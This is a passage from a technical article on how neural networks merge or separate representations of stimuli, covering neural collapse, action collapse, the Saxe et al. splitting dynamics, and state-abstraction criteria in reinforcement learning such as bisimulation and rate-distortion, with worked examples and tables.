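1. The activations for all images in a class approached their average.
2. The class averages, measured from the average of all images, approached equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
3. The readout's weights for each class came to point in the same direction as that class's average.
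4. The network's choice of label came to match a simple rule, which picks the class with the nearest average.

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages approaches −1/(C − 1), so the angle approaches 180° for two classes, 120° for three and about 96° for ten.

The usual measure of within-class merging compares the variation within classes to the variation between their averages. Suppose one unit responds to two cat images with 0.5 and 1.5 and to two dog images with −0.5 and −1.5. The class averages are 1 and −1, the variance within each class is 0.25 and the variance of the averages is 1, so the ratio is 0.25. If further training changes the responses to 0.9, 1.1, −0.9 and −1.1, the variance within each class falls to 0.01, and so does the ratio. Multiplying every response by 10 leaves the ratio unchanged. For a layer with many units, the measure is

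tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C

where Σ_W and Σ_B are the matrices of within-class and between-class variation, tr adds up the diagonal entries and † is a generalized inverse. In the example, dividing by the two classes gives 0.125 before and 0.005 after.

Most theories of neural collapse use an *unconstrained features model*, which treats the last-layer activations for each training image as freely adjustable numbers. In effect, each image has its own embedding, as the two words did in the gradient argument. All images in a class have the same target, so their activations have the same best position. The model leaves out the pixels and the shared weights, so it can't account for any effect of visual similarity between images.

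Neural collapse is also a weaker sign of useful learning than feature collapse. A network could produce the same last-layer activations for all its training photographs of dogs even if its early layers hadn't learned any features that dogs share.

### New images

A network that merges training images of the same class may not merge new images from that class. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, did not show the same collapse on test images.

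Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, show why the difference matters. Suppose there are two equally common classes. Each class average lies a distance m on the correct side of the boundary between them, and new images vary around the average with total variance v. Both quantities are measured after dividing all activations by the greatest length they can have. The error rate on new images is then at most

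1/(1 + m²/v)

With m = 0.5, this limit is 50% if v is 0.25 and about 4% if v is 0.01. Low variance among the training images helps only if the variance among new images is similarly low.

Sakamoto and Sato also put a bound on the gap between these two variances, and prove that the variance among training images can keep falling long after the network fits them. The delay is large for some strengths of weight decay. They suggest that this explains *grokking*, in which a network starts to solve new examples long after it has learned its training examples. Sheppard and colleagues saw grokking in their modular-division runs.

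The same variance, v, limits how much information a representation can carry about an image beyond its class. With random noise of standard deviation σ added to each rescaled activation, this extra information is at most v/(2σ²) natural-log units. For v = 0.01, the limit is 0.5 units (about 0.7 bits) when σ is 0.1, and 50 units (about 72 bits) when σ is 0.01. A sufficiently precise readout can therefore still identify individual images in a tight cluster.

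### Incomplete collapse

Whether neural collapse occurs depends partly on the *optimizer*, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared six optimizers in more than 3,900 training runs. SGD, which is plain gradient descent on small random batches, takes steps proportional to the gradient. Adam rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Both add weight decay to the gradient before computing the step, while their variants SGDW and AdamW shrink the weights separately.

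The table gives the final results for one network trained on pictures of clothing. Lower numbers are closer to collapse.

| Optimizer | Weight decay | Variation within classes | Departure from equal spacing | Departure from readout alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | in the gradient | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGDW | separate | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | in the gradient | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
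| AdamW | separate | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that AdamW doesn't produce neural collapse. Their theoretical argument uses the fact that the four properties can hold only if the readout's weights for all the classes add up to zero. In cross-entropy training, the gradients for the different classes always add up to zero, so under SGD, weight decay gradually removes any imbalance in the starting weights. An optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient breaks this cancellation. For example, the gradients −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 add up to zero, but their signs add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues prove that under such a sign-based version of AdamW, the sum of the weights settles at a nonzero value.

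This is strong evidence against the full symmetrical arrangement, but much weaker evidence against merging. Even under AdamW, variation within classes fell by 97% from its starting value, compared with 99.5% under Adam. The optimizer had a larger effect on the spacing of the classes and the alignment of the readout. Weight decay mattered in all these experiments, as one would expect from the gradient argument, although the researchers can't rule out eventual collapse without it.

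Harder tasks leave more variation within classes. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, kept substantial variation within classes, and that it was greatest in the classes they recognized worst. One network, ResNet-50, labelled every image correctly in its best class and only 16% in its worst. Papyan and colleagues had also used ImageNet, but they trained on a sample of 600 images per class, without the random alterations usually used to vary the training images, and continued until training accuracy passed 99.6%. Training to that point probably explains part of the difference in results, since ordinary ImageNet training often stops well before the terminal phase.

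Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, identify another obstacle, which is that training can reduce its objective by changing the lengths of activations and weights without improving the angles between classes. For example, doubling all the activations and halving the readout's weights leaves every class score unchanged but cuts the usual penalty on those weights to a quarter. When they fixed all these lengths at 1 and changed the training objective accordingly, their networks scored at least 95% on measures of collapse. Similarly, LayerNorm helped in the sentence task by stopping differences in length from keeping words apart.

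Neural collapse also depends on the layer and on how it is measured. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that earlier work found a weaker form in intermediate layers, farther from the readout. The paper also tracks a measure modelled on brain-imaging maps of which regions are active together, and finds that this measure becomes more variable within each class as the activations converge.

Language models depart further from the original conditions. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists equally large classes and training past zero error among those conditions. In next-word prediction, each possible word is a class, and some words are far more common than others. Training usually goes through most of the text only once, so the model has little opportunity to keep reducing its error on sentences it has already learned.

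### States that call for the same action

A reinforcement-learning agent that chooses among a few actions resembles a classifier whose labels are the best actions. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (*Imitate Optimal Policy*, 2025) looked for neural collapse in agents that learn by *policy gradient*, a method that directly raises the probability of actions that lead to high reward. In what they call *action collapse*, the last-layer activations for all states with the same best action converge, and the average activations for different actions become equally spaced.

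Zhou and colleagues found action collapse in a small grid world with four movements and 12 states. The agent explored every state, each movement was best in the same number of states, and all states came up equally often. Action collapse also appeared in a car-racing game, but not in Breakout or Pong. Zhou and colleagues attribute its absence to incomplete exploration and the unequal frequency of states and actions. The evidence from Breakout and Pong comes only from the readout's weights, because these games have no fixed list of states to average over.

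They then fixed the readout's weights in an equally spaced arrangement and trained only the layers before it. In a simplified model with freely adjustable activations, they prove that the activations for states with the same best action still merge, even if some actions are best in many more states than others. Agents trained this way learned faster and more reliably in more than ten environments, but their higher rewards don't by themselves show that the activations merged. The proof also doesn't cover real networks, where activations for different states depend on the same weights.

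Grouping states by their best action can erase differences in value. An agent one step from an exit and an agent three steps away may both do best to move up, but the nearer one can expect its reward sooner. A readout that only chooses actions does not need this difference. If another readout estimates value from the same layer, as in one version of Trumpp and colleagues' agent, the training error from the value readout will tend to keep the two states' representations distinct.

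### Splitting from a common start

Stimuli can also begin with almost the same representation and move apart during training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out this process exactly for a simple network. It takes an item such as a canary as input and predicts the item's properties. Two layers of weights multiply the input in turn, with no zeroing step between them:

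ŷ = W₂W₁x

The weights start small and random, so the representation W₁x is close to zero for every item. Saxe and colleagues also assume that the inputs are about equally dissimilar, so any later similarity among the representations must come from the properties.

Consider a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four can grow, both animals can move, both plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The correlations between items and properties separate into independent patterns, each with a strength s called its *singular value*. In this example, the pattern common to all items has strength √7, or about 2.65, and the animal–plant distinction has strength √3, or about 1.73. The distinction between canary and salmon and the one between oak and rose both have strength 1. The network learns a pattern of strength s in a time of about

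t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where ε is the small starting strength of the pattern in the network and τ sets the unit of time. With ε = 0.001, the animal–plant distinction takes 4.3τ to learn and the distinction between canary and salmon takes 6.9τ. Broad distinctions come first here because they account for more of the properties.

The representation of an item has one coordinate for each pattern, whose size grows with the square root of how much of the pattern the network has learned. The following distances come from Saxe and colleagues' equations for this example:

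| Time | Canary to salmon | Canary to oak |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2.5τ | 0.51 | 1.21 |
| End of training | 1.41 | 1.65 |

At the start, the items have merged only in the sense that the absolute distances between them are small, since every pair is equally far apart. But the readout's weights are also small, so its output is nearly the same for every item. By 2.5τ, the canary and salmon are less than half as far apart as the canary and oak. This relative similarity later weakens as the network learns the properties that distinguish the two animals.

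The order in which the network learns patterns depends on having two layers of weights. Each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights, so a pattern grows slowly while both are small and then accelerates. With only one layer, all patterns approach their final strengths at the same relative rate. Small starting weights also matter, because a network that starts with large random weights already has large differences between items, including many that the task doesn't need.

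### Similarity that appears and then fades

Neural collapse predicts that all the class averages end up equally far apart, which would erase similarity between classes. A car would then be as far from a truck as from a dog. Yet language models do represent similarities, even though a long passage of text seldom occurs twice with different next words. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) reconciles the prediction with this observation in experiments with artificial languages.

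In the simplest language, each input consists of a unique identification number, a specific colour word such as "dark red" and a specific shape word such as "small circle". The correct output is one of eight labels, each combining one of two general colours with one of four general shapes. The label for red circles is as different from the label for red squares as from any other, so the labels don't indicate that the two share a colour. Transformers of various sizes trained on the same 800 examples thousands of times.

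The researchers measured the similarity between every pair of last-layer representations and compared these similarities with two idealized patterns. One pattern was based on how many general attributes the inputs share, and the other only on whether they have the same label. After about 30 passes through the data, the similarities closely matched the attribute pattern. After 10,000 passes, they had moved towards the label pattern. Examples with the same label became more similar throughout training, while examples with different labels but a shared colour or shape were similar at first and later became less so.

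The gradient argument suggests one reason why red circles and red squares have similar representations early in training. "Dark red" and "light red" play interchangeable roles, so their embeddings should move closer together. Red circles and red squares both contain these words, so their representations share a part until further training separates the labels.

The largest transformers showed the early grouping most clearly, so a lack of space can't explain it. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis reproduced the same sequence in a much simpler network that sums word vectors and scales the result to length 1. They prove that, under certain starting conditions, the first step of gradient descent favours similarity between inputs that share attributes, and that error is lowest when the labels are equally spaced. When the network didn't scale the sum, the similarities remained at the end of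 training.

The similarity between labels faded less completely in the other two languages. In the language with unequal label frequencies, some of it remained. In the language with a tree-shaped grammar, it appeared later and lasted longer, especially in narrow transformers. It could remain visible in earlier layers after it had weakened near the readout.

All these experiments repeated a small dataset many times. A language model trained only once on most of its text may finish training while similarities are still strong, but the experiments didn't test this. Short passages also complicate the question, since the same few opening words often have several different continuations.

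### When each process applies

Splitting best describes a network that starts with small weights and has to give two stimuli different outputs. Stimuli that share most of their targets tend to separate late. Merging best describes stimuli that have the same targets but whose representations start far enough apart for the difference to matter, as with random word embeddings or a network already trained on another task. The difference shrinks quickly if it affects the output; otherwise, how much it shrinks depends on weight decay and the length of training. Both processes can happen at once, as they did in the colour-and-shape language.

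Reinforcement learning makes either process less regular. In the Atari network, the target depends on the network's own estimates, which change during training, so two states that should have the same value may temporarily have different targets.

For stimuli that never occur in training, the outcome depends on the shared weights. In the eight-stimulus task, suppose the input codes red as +c and blue as −c, and a cross as +s and a ring as −s. A linear network with small starting weights learns to predict a reward of 1 for touching a red cross and −1 for touching a blue ring. Its gradients are always multiples of these two inputs, so its prediction for a red ring approaches

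(c² − s²)/(c² + s²)

If colour and shape are equally strong in the input, the prediction is 0. If colour is twice as strong as shape, the prediction is 0.6, and the agent touches the red ring. If shape is twice as strong as colour, the prediction is −0.6, and the agent doesn't touch it.

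## Which stimuli an agent can merge without loss

Training tends to merge stimuli that have the same targets. In a task with several steps, stimuli can match in the rewards they bring, in their value, or only in which action is best. An encoder that merges stimuli on any of these grounds still allows the best possible policy as long as the task stays fixed. The choice of grounds affects what the agent loses if the task changes and whether it can learn the best policy.

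The standard model of such a task is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a probability P(s′ | s, a) for each possible next state s′, and a discount γ. "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The *optimal action value* Q*(s, a) is the discounted total reward that an agent can expect if it takes a in s and then acts as well as possible:

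Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

The sum runs over next states, and V*(s′), the value of s′, is the largest of its action values. For now, we assume that every state produces one stimulus of its own, so merging stimuli means merging states.

### Four criteria

In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman arranged many earlier proposals for merging states into one hierarchy. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, restates it. From finest to coarsest, two states may share a cell if they have:

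1. the same reward for every action, and the same probability of moving into each cell (*bisimulation*);
2. the same optimal value for every action;
3. the same best action and the same value for it;
4. the same best action.

Any partition that meets one of these criteria also meets the ones below it.

Bisimulation requires two states in the same cell to lead to next states in the same cells, but the next states themselves can differ. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, give the example of a dishwashing robot. New wallpaper in the kitchen affects neither the rewards nor the dishes, so two views that differ only in the wallpaper can share a cell. They also explain why matching immediate rewards isn't enough. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the reward depends only on the cart's position and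 the pole's angle. An encoder that kept only these two would merge a pole at rest with one falling fast at the same angle. The encoder must also keep the cart's and pole's velocities, because they affect later rewards.

A small example separates the four criteria. The discount is 0.9 and the agent can choose L or R.

| State | Choosing L | Choosing R | Q* for L | Q* for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 and S2 | pays 0.9 and ends | pays 0 and ends | 0.9 | 0 |
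| S3 | pays 0 and leads to T | pays 0 and ends | 0.9 | 0 |
| S4 | pays 0.9 and ends | pays 0.5 and ends | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| S5 | pays 2 and ends | pays 0 and ends | 2 | 0 |
| T | pays 1 and ends | pays 1 and ends | 1 | 1 |

In S3 the agent waits one step for a reward of 1, so L is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, as in S1. Bisimulation separates S3 from S1 because their rewards and next states differ, but matching action values merges them. S4 has the same best action and value as S1, but R is worth more in S4. S5 shares only its best action with the others. T keeps its own cell throughout.

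| Criterion | Cells | After a charge of 0.6 on L | After a discount of 0.5 and a charge of 0.7 on L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | {S1, S2}, {S3}, {S4}, {S5} | no loss | no loss |
| Same action values | {S1, S2, S3}, {S4}, {S5} | no loss | loss |
| Same best action and value | {S1, S2, S3, S4}, {S5} | loss | loss |
| Same best action | {S1, S2, S3, S4, S5} | loss | loss |

Li, Walsh and Littman define a fifth criterion, between bisimulation and equal optimal action values. It allows two states to be merged only if they have the same action values under every policy. Here the groups are {S1, S2, S3}, {S4} and {S5}, because every action in T gives a reward of 1.

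### When the task changes

Suppose choosing L now carries a penalty of 0.6. L is worth 0.3 in S1 to S4 and 1.4 in S5. T is still worth 1, since the agent can avoid the penalty there by choosing R. R is worth 0.5 in S4, so among S1 to S5 it is now the best action only in S4. An agent that has merged S4 with S1, S2 and S3 must respond to all four alike. If they are equally common, its average reward across them is 0.3 if it chooses L and 0.125 if it chooses R. An agent that distinguished S4 from the other three could average 0.35.

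Separating S1 from S3 takes two changes. Suppose the discount drops to 0.5 and the charge on L is 0.7. In S1, L is worth 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, which beats R. In S3, L is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.7 = −0.2, so R is better. If S1, S2 and S3 are equally common, an agent that merges them earns at most 0.07 on average, half of what it could earn by treating S3 separately. The charge alone would leave L worth 0.2 in all three states, and the lower discount alone would leave L better than R in each.

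S1 and S2 can still be merged without loss after both changes because each action has the same consequences in both. Any discount, and any penalty that depends only on the action, affects them equally. But a merge is lossless only for some range of tasks. If S1 and S2 are the same kitchen with different wallpaper, and a new task rewards the robot for going where the wallpaper is blue, then even the bisimulation partition causes a loss.

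All four criteria also assume that every state has a definite reward. In the eight-stimulus task, training never specified the reward for touching a red ring, so it doesn't determine which cell the red ring belongs in. An agent that merges the red ring with the red cross loses no reward during training but may lose a good deal afterwards.

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, used the hierarchy to decide which features an agent can ignore in new tasks. Their method solves several related tasks, finds which features are necessary in each under a chosen criterion, and keeps any feature that is necessary in at least one. In their example, a state has a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. One action raises the colour number with a penalty that grows with the current colour, and another raises the counter with a fixed penalty of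 1. If states are merged only when all their action values match, the agent keeps both positions and the colour, since the colour affects the penalty for one action. If only the best action and its value must match, the agent can also drop the colour, because changing it is never optimal. If only the best action must match, the agent keeps just the horizontal position, and standard planning with that feature alone gives a suboptimal policy in new tasks.

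### Learning after a merge

That last failure arises when the agent estimates values, even though a partition by best action can represent the best policy by definition. Suppose a state U comes before the others. In U, L leads to S1, while R leads to S5 with an immediate penalty of 0.1. With a discount of 0.9, L is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and R is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.70, so the agent should choose R.

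If S1 to S5 are merged, the best policy is still "R in U, L in the shared cell", and the encoder still allows it. But an agent that learns values has only one value, v, for the shared cell. It estimates L in U at 0.9v and R at 0.9v − 0.1, so it prefers L whatever v is and loses 0.89 each time it starts from U.

Walsh and colleagues show that, in general, planning in the merged task yields an optimal policy under every criterion except the best-action one. The same holds for Q-learning, the method behind the Atari network, although merging by best action and value is a borderline case because Q-learning's estimates may never settle. In the cell {S1, S2, S3, S4}, R gives a reward of 0.5 in S4 and 0 in the other states, so its estimate drifts between 0 and 0.5 as the agent meets S4 more or less often. The estimate stays below L's 0.9, so the agent still chooses correctly.

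Methods that search for a policy directly, without estimating values, may succeed even with the coarsest partition. Zhou and colleagues found action collapse, the merging of stimuli that share a best action, in agents of this type. So whether a merge is harmless depends partly on how the agent learns.

### Near matches and the bisimulation metric

Exact criteria often have nothing to work on. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact merging is useless in environments where no two situations are exactly alike. An obvious remedy is to merge states whose optimal action values differ by at most ε. Abel gives an upper limit on the resulting loss of value:

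2εR_max/(1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest reward. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 2, although the agent can never earn more than 10 in total. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, ε would have to be 0.0005. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller, but they show how errors can build up when rewards far in the future count heavily.

As with distances between activations, grouping states whose action values are within ε of each other need not give a partition. Rounding each action value up to the next multiple of some width d, then merging states whose rounded values agree, gives a partition with the same limit on the loss, with d in place of ε. However, it separates some states with nearly equal values. With a width of 0.1, for example, 0.899 rounds up to 0.9 and 0.901 rounds up to 1.0.

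Bisimulation has a graded version too, the *bisimulation metric*, which Norm Ferns and colleagues introduced in 2004. The distance between states s and t is

d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ]

For each action, this adds the difference in reward to the discounted difference W between the two sets of next-state probabilities, then takes the largest sum over all actions. W is the *Wasserstein distance*. If we picture each set of probabilities as a pile of sand spread over the states, W is the least work needed to rearrange one pile into the other, where moving sand between two states takes work equal to the amount moved times d between those states. Because W depends on d, the definition of d refers to itself. We can calculate d by starting with all distances at 0 and applying the formula repeatedly until the numbers stop changing.

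In the example, "ended" counts as a state with zero reward. S1 and S4 match on L, and their rewards for R differ by 0.5, so they are 0.5 apart. For S1 and S3, the rewards for L differ by 0.9. L then ends the task in S1 but leads to T in S3, and T is at distance 1 from the ended state because it gives a reward of 1. The distance between S1 and S3 is therefore 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. If L in S3 led to T only 80% of the time and otherwise ended the task, W would be 0.8 and the distance would be 1.62.

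States at distance 0 are exactly the ones that bisimulation merges, and two states never differ in value by more than the distance between them. But a large distance doesn't imply a large difference in value. S1 and S3 have the same value and are 1.8 apart, while S1 and S5 differ in value by 1.1 and are only 1.1 apart. In S3, the missing reward now and the extra reward later cancel out in value, but the metric adds them together. This makes the metric robust to changes in the task. A penalty on L lowers the reward in both states equally, so these distances don't change.

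### Learning the encoder

A deep agent has no list of states to sort, so it has to learn from samples which stimuli to merge. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) describes two systems, DeepMDP and Deep Bisimulation for Control, that train the encoder φ together with a model of the task. From φ(s) and the action, one predictor estimates the reward and another estimates the next representation, φ(s′). If both predictions are always as good as predictions made from the original state, two stimuli with the same representation must have the same rewards and the same chances of reaching each later representation, which is the definition of bisimulation.

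Requiring accurate prediction prevents harmful merges, but it doesn't make an encoder merge equivalent stimuli, since an encoder that kept every stimulus distinct could predict just as well. Deep Bisimulation for Control encourages these merges by training the distances between representations to match estimates of the bisimulation metric.

Biza, Platt and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference*, used an *information bottleneck* instead. This trains the representation z to maximize

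I(y; z) − βI(s; z)

where I is *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards information about a target y, and the second penalizes information about the stimulus s. Biza and colleagues used the action values as y. They also pushed the representations to form a limited number of clusters with regular transitions between them, and these clusters serve as the cells.

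One of their tests was Column World, a grid with 30 rows and 3 columns. Any action taken in the right-hand column earns a reward of 1 and every other action earns 0, so only the column matters and the 90 states reduce to three groups. The representations formed three groups, one for each column. The researchers had allowed six clusters, and the method divided all six among the three columns. The result was still a bisimulation, but finer than necessary. The researchers also prove that every optimal solution of their objective is a bisimulation under idealized conditions, including deterministic transitions.

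Column World also shows why Biza and colleagues trained on action values rather than rewards. The left and middle columns both give a reward of 0, so a model trained on rewards can distinguish them only if it also predicts where actions lead. With a discount of 0.9, the three columns have different values: 8.1, 9 and 10. Without the action values, their model tended to merge all the states into a single cell. An earlier information-bottleneck method trained its cells to predict an expert's actions. Biza and colleagues object that such cells can represent only the policies in the training data, so an agent can't use them to plan for a new goal. The same weakness appeared above when a penalty on L made R the best action in S4.

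#### Sparse rewards

Collapse is a more general danger when rewards are rare. Suppose an agent hasn't yet found any reward. Every reward difference in its data is 0, so the formula for the metric reduces to d = γW. W can't exceed the largest distance between any two states, so if γ is 0.9, each round of updates shrinks that largest distance to at most 90% of its previous value, and less than 1% remains after 50 rounds. The only solution is d = 0 for every pair, and an encoder that fits it exactly gives all stimuli the same representation. This merge is correct for a task without rewards, but it leaves the agent poorly equipped to explore, or to learn once it finds a reward.

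Finding the reward only partly solves the problem. In a corridor with one available action, where the only reward is 1 for the last step, the last two positions are 1.9 apart by the metric. Fifty steps further back, neighbouring positions are only 0.01 apart, a difference that errors in the encoder's training could easily hide.

An encoder trained only to predict the next representation can end up merging all stimuli. Allen and colleagues note that the encoder produces both the input and the target of this prediction, so it can reduce the error to zero by outputting the same constant for everything. Predicting the next image instead prevents this, but then the representation has to keep every detail of the picture, including irrelevant ones such as the wallpaper.

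One method trains an encoder on two tasks that don't need rewards. The network must identify which action led from one stimulus to the next, and distinguish real pairs of successive stimuli from random pairs. A representation that was the same for every stimulus would fail at both. In a 6 by 6 grid world shown as images, an agent whose encoder was trained this way before any reward arrived learned as well as an agent that was given its exact position. On a set of simulated control tasks, the method needed less experience than the leading image-based methods, and often matched or beat agents that received hand-designed descriptions of the state.

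This kind of training avoids collapse but compresses somewhat less. A wall pattern that lasts for a whole episode helps the network recognise which stimuli belong together, so the training may well preserve the pattern, even though bisimulation would discard it.

### Stimuli that look the same

So far, every stimulus has identified its state. But two states that call for different responses often produce the same stimulus (*perceptual aliasing*). An encoder that receives only the current stimulus cannot tell them apart, so the agent has to use its history of stimuli and actions.

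*Causal states* are the cells of a partition of histories. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if they give the same predictions for everything that follows:

P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

An agent can merge two histories when they give the same predictions about later stimuli given its later actions. This definition comes from James Crutchfield and Karl Young's 1989 work in physics. It gives the coarsest partition of histories that loses no predictive information.

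*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to grid worlds in which the agent must fetch a key before it can go through a door. The current stimulus doesn't show whether the agent has the key. Two routes from the key to the same square predict the same future, so they share a causal state. Reaching that square without the key predicts a different future, so the same stimulus belongs to two causal states.

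A recurrent network, which updates an internal memory at each step, learned to predict the next stimulus and reward. In one version the agent used this memory directly, and in another it used discrete cells into which the memory patterns had been sorted. In both, it learned its actions by Q-learning with a small neural network. Its reward was −0.1 per step, 0.5 for the key and 1 for the door.

| What the agent received | Average reward, first layout | Average reward, second layout |
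|---|---|---|
| Current stimulus only | −9.46 | −9.48 |
| Full list of past stimuli | −0.91 | 0.23 |
| Memory trained only to earn reward | −9.75 | −5.63 |
| Memory trained to predict | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| The same memory, sorted into cells | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| True state, including the key | 0.44 | 0.30 |

The memory helped because it was trained to predict. In the first layout, a memory trained only on reward did slightly worse than no memory. The discrete cells did poorly in the second layout because the learning procedure failed to use the information in them. That information was sufficient, since the agent scored 0.30 when Zhang and colleagues treated the same cells as a map and computed the shortest path to the reward.

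Two harder tests used images. In a T-shaped maze based on the game Doom, an intermittent signal showed which end held the goal, and the agent learned faster with the predictive memory than with two other memory-based methods. The second test used ten Atari games in which each frame had a 50% chance of being blank. The predictive memory had the highest average score in seven games, but in most of these its 95% confidence interval overlapped the runner-up's, so the Atari evidence is modest.

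Zhang and colleagues prove that histories in the same causal state are also bisimilar, provided that the future they predict includes the rewards, so an agent can safely merge them. Zhang and colleagues also describe causal states as the coarsest bisimulation, which seems too strong when stimuli contain irrelevant detail. For example, histories from two kitchens with different wallpaper predict different images, so they belong to different causal states, even though a dishwashing agent could merge them.

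An encoder can also create aliasing in a task that had none. In an example from Allen and colleagues, a deterministic task has four states and two actions. When an encoder merges two of the states, one of the actions from the merged cell seems to lead back to the starting cell half the time. If the agent remembers where it came from, the outcome is certain again. But the other action can keep the agent in the merged cell for any number of steps, so the agent may need to remember arbitrarily far back. Memory can therefore recover a distinction that the encoder removed, but the original task required no memory.

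There is some evidence that transformers represent predictive states too. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from artificial sources with a few hidden states. An ideal observer of such a source assigns a probability to each hidden state and updates it after every token. Histories that give the observer the same probabilities predict the same future, so they belong to the same causal state. A linear map could recover these probabilities from the transformers' activations, even where differences in them affected only the predictions for tokens after the next one.

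In the terms used earlier, the histories agree on a feature. Given Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, the rest of the activations almost surely still distinguish them. The experimenters also knew the sources' hidden states in advance, which isn't possible for ordinary text.

### Merging when capacity is short

If an agent has room for fewer cells than bisimulation requires, it has to merge states that differ, and the least harmful choice depends on how one measures harm. *Rate-distortion theory*, which Claude Shannon developed for lossy compression, describes the trade-off between the *rate*, the number of bits the representation keeps about the input, and the *distortion*, the average error that results.

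The five-state example shows how cells combine as capacity shrinks. Suppose S1 to S5 are equally common, leave T aside, and let one member of each cell represent the others. The distortion is then the average bisimulation distance between a state and its representative.

| Number of cells | Best partition | Rate in bits | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | {S1, S2}, {S3}, {S4}, {S5} | 1.92 | 0 |
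| 3 | {S1, S2, S4}, {S3}, {S5} | 1.37 | 0.10 |
| 2 | {S1, S2, S4, S5}, {S3} | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 1 | {S1, S2, S3, S4, S5} | 0 | 0.68 |

S3 is the last state to merge with S1 here, but the first in the hierarchy. If the distortion were the difference in optimal action values, merging S3 with S1 would have added no distortion. So to predict which stimuli a capacity-limited agent will merge, we also need to know which errors its training penalizes.

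Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, applies this trade-off to actions as well as states. Its method minimizes

I(S̄; S) + λI(Ā; S, A | S̄) + βD

where S and A are the original state and action, S̄ and Ā are their compressed versions, and D is the average distortion. The first term counts the bits that the representation keeps about states, and the second counts the extra bits it keeps about actions. A small β gives a coarse representation and a large β a fine one (the reverse of its role in Biza and colleagues' formula). The encoder can be *soft*, which means that it assigns a state to several cells with different probabilities.

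Compressing actions allows merges that the earlier criteria rule out. When a person walks, "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg if the left is planted, and the left leg if the right is planted. The two situations call for different actions, so all the criteria in the hierarchy keep them separate. They become equivalent once each left-leg action is matched with its right-leg counterpart. The agent must still record which leg is planted somewhere, or it wouldn't know which one to move.

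The paper also proposes a rule for how coarse a representation should be at each stage of learning. The error in the agent's values is at most

(learning error + abstraction error)/(1 − γ)

where the learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the compressed task, and the abstraction error comes from the compression itself. With γ = 0.9, a learning error of 0.1 and an abstraction error of 0.5, the limit is 6. Further practice with the same cells can only bring it down to 5, so it makes more sense to split some cells. The agent therefore starts with a coarse representation and refines it when the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error.

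Rosas tested the rule on three standard tasks: Four Rooms, a navigation problem; Taxi, in which the agent picks up and delivers a passenger; and DoorKey, in which the agent needs a key to reach the goal. The percentages give the effective number of distinct state–action pairs that each method keeps. For the adaptive method, they are measured when the agent's policy first became optimal.

| Task | Original pairs | Exact bisimulation | Exact merging with matched actions | Adaptive method |
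|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 100% | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 100% | 20% | 13% |

Exact bisimulation merged nothing in any of the three tasks, which supports Abel and colleagues' complaint about exact criteria. The adaptive method did much better because it tolerates errors in value that don't change the best action. That tolerance moves it towards the coarse end of the hierarchy, and the earlier example suggests that some of the merged states might need different actions if the rewards changed. The reported results measure performance on the original tasks.

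The kind of compression varied with the task. In Four Rooms, the method mostly merged states and kept 86% of the effective actions. In Taxi, it kept only 24% of the actions, because picking up and dropping off a passenger are useful in few places.

In a fourth task, computers in a ring fail more often when their neighbours are down, and at each step the agent can restart one machine or do nothing. With N machines there are 2ᴺ states, but the fraction of state–action information the agent needed to reach 99% of the best return fell as N grew. The compressed states mainly encoded local patterns of failure and the total number of failed machines. All these tasks are small enough for a program to list every state and action. Rosas leaves the extension to agents that learn from samples for future work.

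## Analogies from animal learning, perception and philosophy

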